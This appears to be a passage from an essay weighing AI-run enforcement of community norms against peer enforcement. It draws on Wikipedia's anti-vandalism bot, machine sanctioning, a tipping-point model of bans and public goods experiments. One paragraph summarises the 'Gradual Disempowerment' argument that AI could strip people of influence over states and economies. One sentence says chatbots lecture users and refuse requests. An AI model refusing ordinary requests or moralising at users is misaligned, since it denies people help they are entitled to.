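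Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, raised a concern about "perfect enforcement" in *The Future of the Internet* (2008). If devices prevent every violation, people can no longer tell whether they behave well because of their character or because they have no alternative. Zittrain contrasts this with the Dutch town of Drachten, which removed most of its traffic signs and saw safety improve, apparently because drivers had to pay attention to each other. However, the town also redesigned its junctions, so removing the signs may not have caused the improvement.

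Brownsword's and Zittrain's arguments apply much more to systems that block violations than to systems that penalize them. A driver can still choose to speed past a camera, and passengers can still object. When a filter stops a post before anyone sees it, the user can't choose to break the rule and other people have nothing to object to.

### Dependence on the system and its owners

If a group has lost the ability to enforce its norms, it should struggle when its enforcement software fails. ClueBot NG, a program that reverses vandalism on the English-language Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found that bad edits stayed up for almost twice as long without it, but that others eventually reversed them, so Wikipedia could still cope. But these outages were brief, and the toy club could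 also have coped with a brief outage in its first three years. Other software may also have done some of the reversing.

A group can also depend on an AI system in that someone outside the group decides what the system punishes. Leibo and colleagues consider whether machines should sanction people at all. They think people could learn norms this way, for example from an artificial teacher that corrects disruptive children. Chatbots already sanction people mildly when they refuse requests or lecture users about the assumptions behind their questions.

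They worry mainly about who would have the authority to choose which behavior machines are made to rebuke. A government could, for instance, require every chatbot to rebuke impolite speech, which they consider rather dystopian for a liberal democracy. But they acknowledge that elected governments have legitimately tried to change norms before, as in campaigns against smoking.

Leibo and colleagues would prefer each community to adapt its own AI, which would keep learning from how members react to it and to each other. This gives the community control over the rules, but only if members keep reacting. If they leave all the correcting to the AI, it will have nothing new to learn from and may keep enforcing norms from several years ago. Members who dislike the result can leave, though that is hard if their friends stay.

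Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much broader argument about economies, cultures and states. They think these systems serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because the systems need human work and thought to function. If AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because organisations that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't.

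The same reasoning can apply to enforcement. A government that relies on police officers, jurors and witnesses will struggle to enforce a law that most of them reject, but software could let it enforce the law without their cooperation. A hobby forum faces less competitive pressure to automate than a business does, but it can still lose members to a tidier forum.

Kulveit and colleagues note that it is hard to see how much depends on human participation because we have never seen institutions without it. For the same reason, no past case can be used to test their prediction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like theirs for assuming uninterrupted technical progress and ignoring how technology becomes embedded in society. Ontario provides a small example of what such scenarios can miss, because it banned speed cameras, a form of automated enforcement,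 even though they were working.

### A temporary mandate with lasting benefits

Enforcement can also move a society to a better state that lasts without it. Schmelz and Bowles, whose survey found so much resistance to compulsory climate policies, illustrate this with a model of a city that bans cars from its centre unless they are electric. In each period some people replace their car, and person $i$ buys an electric one if

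$$c_e(e_t) - v_i < c_c.$$

Here $c_c$ is the cost of owning and running a conventional car, $c_e(e_t)$ is the cost of an electric one, and $e_t$ is the share of cars that are electric. As that share rises, electric cars get cheaper because manufacturers produce them more cheaply and charging stations spread. The last term, $v_i$, is how much extra the person would pay to drive electric for the sake of the climate.

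This society can settle in either of two states. In an invented example, the share of electric cars stays at 10% while only enthusiasts will put up with the cost, or at 85% once the cars are cheap and convenient. The tipping point between the two is 40%. A share below that falls back towards 10%, and a share above it climbs to 85% without further help.

The ban makes conventional cars less useful, but it also causes resentment, which lowers $v_i$. If the resentment is moderate, the ban can push the electric share past the tipping point, and the city can then lift it. Schmelz and Bowles add that values may then recover, provided the resentment doesn't outlast the ban. If the resentment is severe, a high electric share can't sustain itself, and the city has to keep the ban permanently.

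The toy club also has a tipping point when 40% of members are willing to object, and AI enforcement could help it rise past that point. Suppose adverts have overrun a forum and only 30% of members are still willing to object. A filter removes the adverts, discouraged members see some point in defending the forum again, and the willing share rises to 50%. The forum could then switch off the filter and rely on its members to object to new adverts.

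The comparison is imperfect because charging stations remain after a car ban ends, whereas only people's habits and expectations sustain a norm. Toronto's drivers sped up again after the cameras were removed, so enforcement had not taken them past any tipping point. Schmelz and Bowles also cite Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which almost eliminated the bags after 2002, apparently by reminding shoppers of environmental values they already held. But Ireland kept the tax, so the example doesn't show whether shoppers would have continued to avoid the bags without it.

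Schmelz and Bowles also describe how enforcement can damage institutions when resentment of one rule spreads to other policies and to the people behind them. They think this happened during the pandemic, when anger at mask and vaccine mandates seems to have grown into hostility towards health workers, governments and scientists.

### The faults of peer enforcement

Peer enforcement has serious faults of its own, so a group may be better off with less of it. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* cites experiments in which players punished cooperators or took revenge on those who had punished them. Players may also disagree about how much everyone should contribute, and so punish each other for breaking different norms. A single punisher avoids these problems, though it doesn't always increase cooperation.

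Many decent people also dislike confrontation. Members who vote for an AI moderator may be making the same choice as the cooperators who handed over their power to punish in the experiment by Gross and colleagues. But the punishers in that experiment belonged to the group, so the group kept people who knew how to enforce its norms.

Taking enforcement away from peers can also make it less effective. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which punishment by peers promoted cooperation more than punishment by a central authority. Elected authorities seem to be an exception.

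Software does not reliably remove prejudice either. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that both automated systems and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts. Another study found that software often gave drag queens' posts high toxicity scores because it misread playful insults. Still, an operator can test a filter on thousands of posts and correct it, which is hardly possible with a clique of hostile members.

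The best argument for central enforcement is that it protects people who are willing to cooperate. In Stagnaro and colleagues' public goods game, players contributed 46% of their money without punishment and 83% with it. A 5% chance of inspection worked about as well as a 20% chance, even though it gave players no financial reason to comply. The fine was 1.5 points for each point held back, so at 5% the expected penalty was only 0.075 points, while holding back a point gained the player at least 0.5.

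Automation makes it easy to check everything, but a group may get most of the protection by checking far less. If the result carried over to the toy club, an AI system that dealt with one breach in twenty would keep most members honest. People would handle the other breaches, and newcomers could see them do it.
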